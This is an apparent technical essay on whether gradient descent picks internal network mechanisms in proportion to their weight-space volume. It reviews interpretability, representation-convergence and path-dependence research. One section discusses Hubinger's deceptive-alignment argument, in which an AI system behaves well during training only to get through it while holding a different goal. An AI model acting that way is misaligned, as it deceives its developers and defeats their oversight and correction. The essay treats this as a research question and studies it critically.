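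The split depends on how one draws the weights. Drawing them from a bell curve with equal spread in each direction hardly changes it, leaving B at about 67%. But fixing all the biases at zero, which seems like a minor change, eliminates mechanism A, because every unit then outputs 0 when its inputs are 0, and no unit can compute AND, NAND or NOR. Every random network that computes XOR then uses B.

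SGD cannot train this network, because a slight change to a weight almost never changes a threshold unit's output, so the gradient is almost always zero. The example therefore shows only that the function does not determine the mechanism. It does not show which mechanism training would tend to produce in a similar network with smoother units.

### Many explanations of a single network

If a network has smoother units, we may not be able to tell which gates it uses even when we know all its weights. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR and counted how many explanations passed the tests that interpretability researchers use. They define an explanation as an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs.

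They listed every possible circuit in the network, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, with one range of activations standing for 0 and another for 1, consistent with the readings of the units feeding into it. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate formulas for XOR and looking for groups of units that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, the experimenter changes an intermediate value in the formula, makes the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checks that the formula and the network give the same output. Both formulas passed perfectly, and together they had 159 different placements in the network.

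Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the count, but using more than four gates did not clearly lower it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

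Many of the tens of thousands of algorithms attributed to the small XOR network come from permissive tests, so the count does not show that the network runs them all at once. A circuit can pass because it works when everything else is removed, though the intact network may not rely on it. And a unit with four different activations on the four inputs can be divided into 0s and 1s at several points, so the same unit passes for several gates. Neither problem arises in the threshold network above, whose hidden units output only 0 or 1 and which cannot compute XOR without all its connections.

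Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter tests, such as requiring a causal justification for every unit an explanation leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control the network might be good enough. That is a reasonable standard for engineering, but it does not help define P(m|f,S), because the probabilities of the mechanisms need not add up to 1 unless some rule assigns each network exactly one mechanism.

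### Networks with different insides and the same outputs

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how far hidden representations can vary while the function stays fixed. They mostly analysed linear networks with one hidden layer, which have no ReLU or threshold and compute

ŷ = W₂W₁x,

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and W₁x is the hidden representation. Take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel in the output, but the hidden representation becomes QW₁x. Braun and colleagues derived equations for all the weight settings that minimise the training error, and found that these allow almost any hidden representation. In one task, the network had to learn the positions of items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solved it perfectly and whose hidden representations, when plotted,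 formed the shape of an elephant.

They then did much the same with a 1,024-hidden-unit ReLU network trained on MNIST. They adjusted its weights so that the activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any image in the training set.

Ordinary training does not produce elephants, so something must narrow the choice. For linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs does so. Robustness to noise in the weights does. A network with a single number in each layer shows why. Suppose the output w₂w₁x should equal x, so that every pair with w₂w₁ = 1 is perfect. If one adds independent noise of variance σ² to both weights, the expected squared error at x = 1 is

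σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴.

The first term is 2σ² when both weights are 1, but 100.01σ² when they are 0.1 and 10. In the full-sized linear networks, the solutions most robust to such noise all produce the same hidden-layer similarity for any given pair of inputs, and this similarity depends only on the training data. A solution that is robust to random changes in its weights has many near-solutions around it. Random sampling could therefore favour some representations over others because of their volume, even when the function is fixed.

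The elephant networks may not differ in mechanism. An invertible Q mixes the hidden quantities without losing any of them, and the next layer undoes the mixing, so it seems most natural to call this one algorithm written in different coordinates. Braun and colleagues show that a network's function doesn't determine its hidden representations. They also show that networks with the same hidden representations can compute different functions, because the layers that take those representations as input can differ.

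Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had earlier found, in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, that ordinary training can produce large internal differences. They trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to predict closing brackets in sequences such as "[()]", with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. A programmer would keep a stack of unmatched opening brackets and look at the top one. In a transformer's attention layers, each position takes a weighted average of information from the positions before it, and the weights form the attention pattern. Earlier researchers had reported attention patterns concentrated on the last unmatched opening bracket, which is the top of that stack.

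Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences shorter than 28 brackets. All reached at least 97% accuracy on similar sequences, but most did not show the stack-like pattern. Across networks from 40 random starts, the average squared difference between attention patterns on one sequence was 2.20 for networks that receive information about each bracket's position and 2.27 for networks that do not, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers forced the first layer to pass on only each bracket's type and depth, the difference in one version fell to 0.24. They also proved that a network can solve the task with uniform attention, which gives every earlier position equal weight. The later computations can recover the answer as long as the contributions of each matched pair of brackets cancel.

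These results are a good reason not to infer an algorithm from attention patterns alone. They are weaker evidence that many mechanisms can compute one function. The networks might share an algorithm that the patterns do not show, and they probably did not compute the same function on all inputs, since their accuracy was far from perfect on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoided the first problem by building the algorithms in by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and turned each into 100 transformers with different weights and architectures. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate.

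They used these networks to test a method for telling whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what that algorithm is. The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task. It then checks whether a variant's representations are closer to those of its original network than to the other network's. The score is near 1 if variants are not consistently closer to their originals, and near 0 if they always are. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The intermediate score suggests that two mechanisms can be partly the same.

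Sun and Toneva also applied the method to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Other researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. So networks that nobody designed to differ can also use different mechanisms for the same behaviour. The two families also differ in training data, however, so this result can't be attributed to the random start alone.

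### Whether training converges on one mechanism

The number of possible mechanisms would matter less if training nearly always found the same one. According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) similarly argues that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text.

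Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from finding the items in a dataset with the most similar activations to each item in one network, doing the same in another network, and measuring the overlap between these nearest neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on many tasks were more alike than those that performed badly. Better language models also matched vision models more closely when the researchers compared language models' activations for captions with vision models' activations for the corresponding images. The highest overlap between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with major differences.

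Part of the trend was an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that several popular similarity measures give wider networks higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also get an advantage because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both, they shuffled which image went with which caption, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a measure that compares all pairs of items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbours. They also proved that unrelated representations have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items. With ten neighbours among 1,024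 items that is about 0.01, so 0.16 is small but well above chance.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the convergence is only local. The study linked all the items in each representation with the shortest possible set of connections and checked which connections two networks shared. This agreement, too, increased with capability, although it concerns the arrangement of the whole dataset. It was weaker when the connections also had to have similar lengths. This evidence suggests that networks converge on which items are related and, to a much lesser extent, on how far apart they are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations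 are converging to.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks can fit the same training data with distinct internal representations. They suggest that simplicity bias leads networks to similar representations anyway, citing Valle Pérez and colleagues among others. But Valle Pérez and colleagues scored functions by their outputs alone, so the two XOR mechanisms count as equally simple. Some further preference among networks with the same function would be needed for them to compute it the same way.

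SGD provably has such a preference in linear networks. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem from *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025). If SGD trains two deep linear networks of a certain kind to the lowest possible loss, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation. This holds even if the networks have different widths and depths and learn from different data. Most weight settings with the lowest loss lack this property, as the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe would suggest. SGD can therefore favor some networks over others with the same outputs. Ziyin and Chuang identify at least six ways to break the alignment, and the theorem does not cover networks with ReLU or other nonlinear units.

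*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for convergence at the level of algorithms. Its method looks for a small set of directions in a layer's activations that is both sufficient for a task (the network still works with only these directions) and necessary (it fails without them). In the simplest test, three transformers learned to predict a random sequence drawn from four symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but in each network three directions out of 64 were necessary and sufficient. These directions were nearly perpendicular from one network to the next, yet they carried almost the same information, with correlations near 0.99. The rule for updating the activations along them also closely matched the rule that generated the sequence.

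Schiffman also studied six language models, from small versions of GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. In all six, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. For the "John and Mary" task, each model used a small set of directions at two places in the network, and the rule connecting the two places carried over from one model family to another. This is compatible with GPT-2 and Pythia having different circuits. Pythia was not among the six, and a few directions with a rule connecting them are a coarser description than a circuit, so two models could match at that level and still use different components.

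Schiffman's experiment on modular addition (addition that wraps around like hours on a clock) involves a similar choice about how finely to describe a mechanism. Three transformers learned to represent numbers as rotations, but they used different sets of rotation speeds. One can call that the same algorithm with different settings or three different algorithms. Researchers have also found two distinct circuits for this task, which is a coarser difference.

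If convergence holds at the relevant level of detail, two networks that SGD has trained to the same function probably share a mechanism. The evidence for this would come from looking inside trained networks and comparing them only with one another, so it would not automatically extend to random networks that fit the same data. Suppose that some training method for a two-unit XOR network always produced mechanism A. Comparing the trained networks with one another would show perfect agreement, even though two thirds of the random networks with the same outputs on every input would use mechanism B.

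## From probabilities of functions to probabilities of mechanisms

In the sampling experiments, SGD finds functions with probabilities roughly proportional to their volumes. Mechanisms have volumes too, since the weight settings that compute a function can use different algorithms. But the experiments don't establish that SGD also finds mechanisms with probabilities roughly proportional to their volumes. If it did, researchers could learn which algorithms to expect in trained networks by calculating volumes, without looking inside the networks.

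Both premises are reasonable, at least for tasks like MNIST, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the first premise is only about functions. SGD could find each function exactly as often as random sampling does and still favour different mechanisms for computing it than random sampling would. This is easy to miss because people summarise the experiments as "SGD is approximately a Bayesian sampler". A real Bayesian sampler finds mechanisms in proportion to their volume by definition, so anyone who takes the summary literally will assume that SGD does too.

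### Who reasons this way

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes the step from functions to weights in his review of *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, a blog post that introduced the Oxford papers. He proposes a simple model of training. Draw starting weights θ at random, and let the optimiser change them to new weights θ′ that perform as well as possible. Without knowing anything about the optimiser, one might guess that

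θ′ ~ P[θ | θ performs optimally],

which is the starting distribution restricted to optimal weights. Wentworth calls this model "kind-of-silly" but concludes that it is basically accurate, and that "θ′ values are sampled roughly in proportion to their density in the prior". Since θ′ is a full setting of the weights, this claim covers everything that depends on the weights, including the mechanism. The experiments support it only for functions. Wentworth himself draws no conclusion about mechanisms. One implication he does draw, that networks generalise well mostly because of the prior and not because of SGD, needs only the result about functions. The lesson he considers most important is broader. He thinks that the same model is a good approximation for overparameterised optimisation in general, not just for neural networks.

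In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) uses the Oxford result in an argument about the internal mechanisms of future AI systems. He compares systems that behave identically during training for different reasons. Some have the goal their developers intended, while others have a different goal and behave well only to get through training. Because behaviour in training can't distinguish them, he asks which kind training favours, and answers for two scenarios. Under high path dependence, the final network depends on the route training takes, while under low path dependence, similar training runs end in essentially the same simple solution.

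Hubinger cites the Oxford experiments as evidence for low path dependence. He describes them as comparing "the probability of a particular final set of weights" under gradient descent and under random sampling. He says that if one believes the result, a Gaussian prior over weights, together with the map from weights to functions, accounts for most of the bias of deep learning. He then ranks the kinds of system under low path dependence by how simple their algorithms are to specify and how much computation they need.

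The experiments did not compare final sets of weights, and could not have done so by counting, because the MNIST network has nearly two million weights and no exact setting of them would ever turn up twice. Hubinger leans only slightly towards low path dependence, calls both scenarios live possibilities and describes his talk as a simplified story. Asked afterwards what he meant by the space of models, he said that weights and functions come close to corresponding but don't do so exactly, because a network can implement the same function in several ways. That approximation may be good enough for questions about generalisation, but questions about mechanism ask which of those ways the network uses.

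*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) gives the most careful version of this argument, which is conditional. It discusses whether developers could make training follow a prior of their choice, such as the circuit prior, which penalises large circuits, or the speed prior, which penalises computations with many consecutive steps. "If SGD is approximately a Bayesian sampler", Hebbar and Hubinger write, it might be possible to approximate some combinations of these priors. These priors rank algorithms, and two networks with the same outputs can have circuits of different sizes. The condition must therefore mean that SGD samples mechanisms in a Bayesian way, which is more than the experiments tested. They also warn that if path dependence is high, training will find some solutions far more easily than others, and nobody could build such a prior.

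### Path dependence is several things

Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a network's behaviour to the details of its training. They then list eight more specific properties, and say they group them only because they suspect, without proof, that the properties occur together. Two of these properties matter here, and one can hold without the other.

One question is how much networks vary across runs when only the random seed changes. Another is whether the bias of training has a closed form. Suppose two computational graphs solve the same task, and we want to know which one a trained network is more likely to match. With a closed form, we could answer by inspecting the graphs, for example by counting their nodes. Without one, we would have to work out what the network learns in the first 10% of training, then what it learns next given the circuits it has already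 formed, and so on through the rest of training.

If SGD sampled mechanisms by volume, the volumes would give its bias in closed form, but runs could still differ. Random sampling of the small XOR network produces mechanism A one third of the time and B the rest, so two independent runs disagree 4/9 of the time, even though there is no training path. A training method that always produced A would be consistent without sampling by volume. So agreement between training runs is not evidence that they follow the Bayesian posterior, nor is disagreement evidence against it.

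Most of the evidence people cite on path dependence is also about outputs. Hubinger mentions experiments in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data. Some of the resulting networks generalised almost identically and others completely differently. As evidence against path dependence, he mentions grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs badly on new examples for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm.

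A comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* gives an example that concerns mechanism more directly. Language models of many sizes suddenly form induction heads, attention components that continue repeated patterns, at around the same point in training. This suggests some consistency for one component, though not for whole networks. Another commenter expects path dependence to vary between training processes and points out that low path dependence is hard to establish. Two trained networks will almost never have the same weights, so one would have to show they are equivalent at some higher level on practically all inputs.

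### The factor that nobody measured

Let P(m|S) be the probability that a network fitted to the training set S uses mechanism m. If some rule assigns each network exactly one mechanism, then

P(m|S) = Σ_f P(m|f,S) P(f|S),

where the sum runs over all test-set functions f. The formula holds for SGD and for random sampling, each with its own probabilities. The Oxford experiments compared P(f|S) under the two procedures. They did not measure P(m|f,S), the share of networks computing f that use m, under either.

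An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose only two functions fit the training data, and both procedures produce them equally often.

| | Random sampling | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of function f₁ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of function f₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of mechanism A among networks computing f₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of mechanism A among networks computing f₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
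| Overall probability of mechanism A | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The last row, the total probability of mechanism A, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 for random sampling and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 for SGD. On a plot of P_SGD(f|S) against P_B(f|S), both functions would still lie exactly on the diagonal, a closer match than in any plot the Oxford group published, even though 82% of randomly sampled networks would use mechanism A and only 18% of SGD-trained networks would.

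More runs wouldn't reveal the difference, because they would only make the estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 more precise. Very common functions have this problem as much as rare ones do. On MNIST, one function accounts for about half of each distribution, so about half of the networks could differ in mechanism between the two procedures without affecting the comparison.

### From weights to functions, but not back

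The inference is valid in the opposite direction. If SGD and random sampling gave nearly the same distribution over weights, they would also give nearly the same distribution over functions and over mechanisms, because applying the same map to two distributions can't move them further apart (the data-processing inequality).

The proof measures distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Under both SGD and random sampling, the probability of any set of functions equals the probability of the set of weight settings that compute them. So every difference between the procedures over functions is also a difference over weights. But some sets of weights contain only some of the settings that compute a given function, and the largest difference may be in one of these. In the invented example, the total variation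 distance is 0 over functions and 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 over mechanisms, so it must be at least 0.64 over weights.

Another measure of distance shows exactly what is missing. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D measures how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another, and it is 0 only if the two are identical. It obeys the rule

D(functions and mechanisms) = D(functions) + average over f of D(mechanisms given f).

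The average weights each function by how often SGD produces it. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is about 2 bits. Comparing functions can show that the first term is small, but the second can still be any size.

The single threshold unit shows that two distributions over weights can differ greatly even when they give each function the same probability. With labels for (0,0) and (1,1), 41/48 of the starting points have to move before the unit fits the data. If training takes tiny steps and stops as soon as both labels are right, every starting point that moves ends up just inside the edge of the region that fits. Posterior samples spread throughout that region. A thin layer along the edge therefore gets about 85% of SGD's probability and almost none of the posterior's. SGD and the posterior would still give each function the same probability if the starting points that move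 divided among the four functions in the posterior's proportions.

The difference in weights doesn't change this unit's mechanism, because the unit has only one way to compute each function. The edge effect would also be weaker in a large network, since most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge. But the difference means that Wentworth's claim about weights could be false even if the function-level result were exact.

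If SGD and random sampling produce different distributions over functions, their distributions over weights must differ at least as much. When Mingard and colleagues randomised some of the training labels, most SGD runs ended in functions absent from the Gaussian process sample. If that sample is a good guide to random networks, SGD and random sampling also differed over weights. So function-level experiments can refute the claim that SGD samples weights in a Bayesian way, but they can't establish it.

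Someone who wants to establish it could start from a theory of how weights move. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, offer one, which treats the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material. They describe each region of weight space by two numbers. The local learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as one tightens the definition of "near-optimal". The spectral dimension measures how fast the volume that SGD has actually visited grows with time. From these they calculate D_ξ, which represents how freely the weights move at a chosen scale ξ. After long training, the density of SGD's weights in the region settles down to

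p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/D_ξ),

where L is the average loss and a friction constant equals 1. For n training examples, the likelihood in Bayes' rule is exp(−nL), so SGD's density is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(nD_ξ). The result is a version of the posterior that takes account of which weights SGD can reach. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that this explains the Oxford findings. In their view, SGD concentrates on some areas more than the posterior does because it cannot reasonably reach others.

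The formula was derived for a region of weight space in which D_ξ is roughly constant, which requires the local learning coefficient to be roughly constant too. Two mechanisms with different coefficients would lie in different regions, and the formula does not give the proportion of runs that enter each. It would apply to mechanisms as well if it held across all of weight space, with D_ξ constant. It also describes networks after very long training, whereas most of the Oxford runs stopped at the first perfect fit. So the theory gives a reason to expect that how easily SGD can reach a mechanism matters, but it does not settle how often SGD ends up at each one.

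### What does follow from the experiments

Comparing functions does tell us something about mechanisms that leave a trace in the test labels. Suppose that every network using mechanism m produces test labels in some set F. Then

P(m|S) ≤ P(F|S),

because every run that ends with m also ends in F.

For example, a hypothetical mechanism sorts handwritten digits by the amount of ink and always gets at least 20 of the 100 test images wrong. The networks trained by SGD made 1.88 errors on average, so at most 9.4% of them can use this mechanism. If more did, the average would exceed 0.094 × 20 = 1.88 even if the rest made no errors. The Gaussian process made 1.61 errors on average, which gives a limit of about 8% for the random networks it approximates. The real figures are probably far lower, since errors on different images are close to independent and most are rare. Even at these limits, the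 mechanism is uncommon under both procedures, so its two probabilities can't differ by much.

If only mechanism m can produce the labels in some set G, then P(m|S) also has a lower bound, P(G|S). In the XOR network with all biases fixed at zero, only mechanism B can compute XOR, so the probability of the function is also the probability of the mechanism. If a researcher could show that each common function has only one feasible mechanism, no further evidence would be needed. The results on multiple mechanisms make this unlikely for networks with thousands of hidden units.

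These bounds exclude mechanisms that label the test images poorly, but they don't help to choose between two that both label them well, which is usually the choice people want to make.

Even so, the experiments may provide some support for the idea that SGD selects mechanisms by volume. To see how much, consider three hypotheses and give each an equal chance of being true beforehand. Suppose that a close match between P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S) has a probability of 0.9 if volume determines which function SGD finds, and 0.1 if ease of reach does. These numbers are illustrative. Bayes' rule then gives the following:

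| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of a close match | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume determines both function and mechanism | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Volume determines the function, ease of reach the mechanism | 33% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Ease of reach determines both | 33% | 0.1 | 5% |

The match slightly confirms the hypothesis that volume determines both function and mechanism, raising its probability from 33% to 47%. All of that increase comes from the hypothesis that ease of reach determines both. The match was equally likely if volume determines only the function, so it doesn't change the relative probability of the two volume hypotheses. However many more matches of this kind researchers found, the probability that volume determines both could never rise above 50%. Someone who instead started out thinking this twice as likely as volume determining only the function would still think so afterwards.

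The two likelihoods need not be exactly equal. If mechanisms tend to produce different test labels, a method that favours the wrong mechanism will also produce functions in the wrong proportions. Suppose 90% of networks using mechanism A compute f₁, compared with 50% of those using B, and random sampling produces A and B equally often. Then f₁ has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If SGD used A 90% of the time, f₁ would have probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The close match is therefore slightly less probable if SGD favours one mechanism. But 0.86 is only about 1.2 times 0.70, and the researchers counted functions as agreeing well when their probabilities were within a factor of ten, so the comparison could easily miss a large change in mechanism.

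### Extending the volume heuristic to mechanisms

The best way to repair the argument is to apply the reasoning behind the Oxford result directly to mechanisms instead of inferring mechanisms from functions. Mingard and colleagues explain the match between SGD and Bayesian sampling by arguing that a huge region of weight space is hard to miss. That explanation doesn't depend on what the networks in the region have in common, so if most of the weight settings that compute f use mechanism A, the region for A should be hard to miss too.

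SGD never uses the test images, which is one consideration in favour of this repair. Its steps depend only on the training loss, so they are unaffected by the boundaries between test-set functions, which researchers created by choosing 100 images. If SGD's runs divide roughly by volume across boundaries as arbitrary as these, perhaps they also do so across the boundaries between mechanisms. It would therefore be reasonable to start with a higher probability for "volume determines both" than for its closest rival.

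But Hebbar and Hubinger point out that a feature the network learns early can remove the need for other features that would do the same job, because once it has lowered the loss, little gradient remains to build them. Two mechanisms for one function do the same job, so SGD may end up with the one it learns faster, even if that one has less volume. By contrast, the common functions on MNIST differ mainly in how they label a few hard test images, and there is no obvious reason why learning one labelling first should block another.

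The heuristic also needs large differences in volume. The volumes of functions differ by tens of orders of magnitude or more, but the volumes of the two mechanisms in the XOR network differ by a factor of two, which is far too small for the heuristic to apply.

Differences in volume between mechanisms are probably larger in larger networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that random weights have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the neighbourhood of the trained model and giving almost the same outputs. With exponents this large, if those for two mechanisms differed by one part in a million, one mechanism would have 10^360 times the volume of the other.

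However, differences in ease of reach may grow with the size of the network in the same way. Suppose that, for each weight, the shape of the loss landscape makes one mechanism 10% easier to reach than its volume would suggest. Over 31 million weights, these factors multiply to about 10^1,300,000. Nobody knows whether real biases accumulate like this, but a mechanism's larger volume guarantees that SGD will favor it only if volumes differ by more than ease of reach does.

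Scherlis and Belrose think that the probability of training ending in a region is proportional to the region's volume at some scales but not at others. They call the claim that training draws samples from the Bayesian posterior the strong volume hypothesis, and consider it likely false for real networks. It fails within a basin where the loss rises more steeply in some directions than in others. They find it more plausible that volume determines how often training ends in each basin.

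A landscape with only two weights shows how both could be true. In this landscape, every point on a long, flat valley floor computes f. Half of the floor's length is 0.1 wide and contains networks that use mechanism A, while the other half is 0.01 wide and contains networks that use B. Random sampling finds A ten times as often as B. But if the ground on both sides slopes straight down to the floor from the same distance away in both halves, equal numbers of starting points lead to each half, and gradient descent finds A and B about equally often. The share of runs that end in the valley as a whole could still match the share its volume implies, so a comparison of functions would show nothing unusual.

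If a ridge separated the two halves, they would be different basins, and the weaker hypothesis would predict ten times as many runs for A. So whether the repair works may depend on whether different mechanisms for a function lie in separate basins or in one connected valley. The valley is clearly connected for some changes to the hidden layer, since the linear networks of Braun and colleagues can move smoothly between many hidden representations without any change in output, although these representations may all count as the same mechanism.

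Testing the repair would require knowing the volumes of at least two mechanisms for the same function and how often SGD finds each. The method Scherlis and Belrose used could help estimate the volumes. It moves a trained network's weights in random directions and measures how far they can go before the outputs change noticeably. One could apply it to networks whose mechanisms are already known. But it estimates the size of only one neighbourhood, while a mechanism's total volume includes every region where networks use it. The method also defines the neighbourhood by outputs, so the mechanism might change within it. None of the function-level experiments measured the volumes of mechanisms, so they leave open whether those volumes differ enough for the heuristic to apply.

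## The Gaussian process comparison and hidden features

As a network's hidden layers become infinitely wide, the network approaches a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), which Mingard and colleagues used to estimate P_B(f|S). Theorems show that in this limit, gradient descent can match the Bayesian posterior over functions exactly while the hidden layers stay as random as they were before training.

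### From a wide random layer to a kernel

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units. If unit j has activation φ_j(x) on input x, the output is

f(x) = (w₁φ₁(x) + ... + w_nφ_n(x)) / √n,

where each output weight w_j comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose we keep the hidden layer fixed and redraw only the output weights. The outputs are then Gaussian, and the covariance between those for two inputs x and x′ is

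K_n(x, x′) = (φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + ... + φ_n(x)φ_n(x′)) / n.

This number measures how similar the two inputs are in the hidden layer. It is an average over independent random units, so as the layer gets wider it approaches a fixed value K(x, x′), where the function K is called the kernel. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same result layer by layer for deep networks, with a variance that shrinks as 1/n. Once nearly all random hidden layers have the same kernel, the outputs follow a single Gaussian distribution, whichever of those layers a network has. Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) extended it to deep networks.

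Let X be the training inputs and Y their numerical labels. Among infinitely wide random networks whose outputs on X equal Y, the output on a new input x is Gaussian with mean and variance

μ(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y,

Σ(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x).

Here K(x, X) lists the similarity of x to each training input, and K(X, X) is the table of similarities among the training inputs. Multiplying by the inverse of that table stops near-duplicate examples from counting twice.

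For example, for ReLU units without biases, inputs of length 1, and weights scaled so that K(x, x) = 1, the kernel depends only on the angle θ between two inputs and equals (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. Two training examples at right angles, labeled +1 and −1, then have a similarity of 0.318. A new input 30° from the first and 60° from the second has similarities of 0.881 and 0.609 to them. The formulas give its output a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so a random network that fits the two examples has an 89% probability of labeling the new input positive.

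The labels affect how the formula combines the similarities but not the similarities themselves. A network that separates odd digits from even ones would use the same kernel as one that separates round digits from angular ones. In *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) explain this in terms of prior and posterior. At finite width, random networks have different kernels, and the training data make some of these more probable than others. At infinite width, all random networks have the same kernel, so the training data cannot change it. They quote Neal, who called the limit "disappointing" because infinite networks have no hidden units that represent hidden features.

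Pleiss and Cunningham illustrate the loss with deep Gaussian processes, a generalisation of neural networks in which even a single hidden unit can represent very complicated functions. When they fitted a noisy step function with one hidden unit, the model learned that inputs on opposite sides of the step are dissimilar and reproduced the jump. As they widened the layer, similarity came to depend only on the distance between inputs, and the fit got worse.

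Another consequence is that a network's outputs, such as one for each digit, remain independent under Bayesian learning at infinite width, however much data there is (*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, 2021). Learning one output does not help with another, even though they share every hidden layer.

### An exact match with untouched hidden layers

Now suppose we draw all the weights at random, freeze the hidden layers, and train only the output weights by gradient descent on the squared error. Each step adds some multiple of each training example's hidden activations to the output weights. The output on x therefore changes by a combination of its similarities to the training examples. If f₀ is the function before training, then once the training errors are gone the network computes

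f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

In the example, the final output at the new input x is f₀(x) + 0.764 × (1 − f₀(x₁)) + 0.366 × (−1 − f₀(x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are the two training inputs. Over many random starts, f₀ averages zero everywhere, so the final output averages 0.764 − 0.366 = 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The posterior has the same mean and standard deviation, and since both distributions are Gaussian, they are identical. Networks trained this way label the new input positive in 89% of runs, the same rate as networks sampled from the posterior.

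Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that this holds for any number of inputs and hidden layers. They credit the general method, called "sample-then-optimize", to a 2017 paper by Matthews and colleagues on Bayesian linear models.

The result requires squared loss, infinite width and output weights that start as draws from the prior. With cross-entropy loss, some outputs keep growing instead of settling at the labels. At finite width, the kernel varies from one network to the next. If the output weights started at zero, every run would end with an output of exactly 0.40, and the label would be positive in 100% of runs instead of 89%. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) restates the result for noisy labels, using a regularised squared loss.

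This is the clearest counterexample to inferring a network's mechanism from function probabilities. If we plotted the trained networks' probabilities against P_B(f|S), every function would lie on the diagonal. But the hidden layers can't contain anything specific to the task, because we drew them without looking at the data. So even a perfect match is not evidence that training has built useful features.

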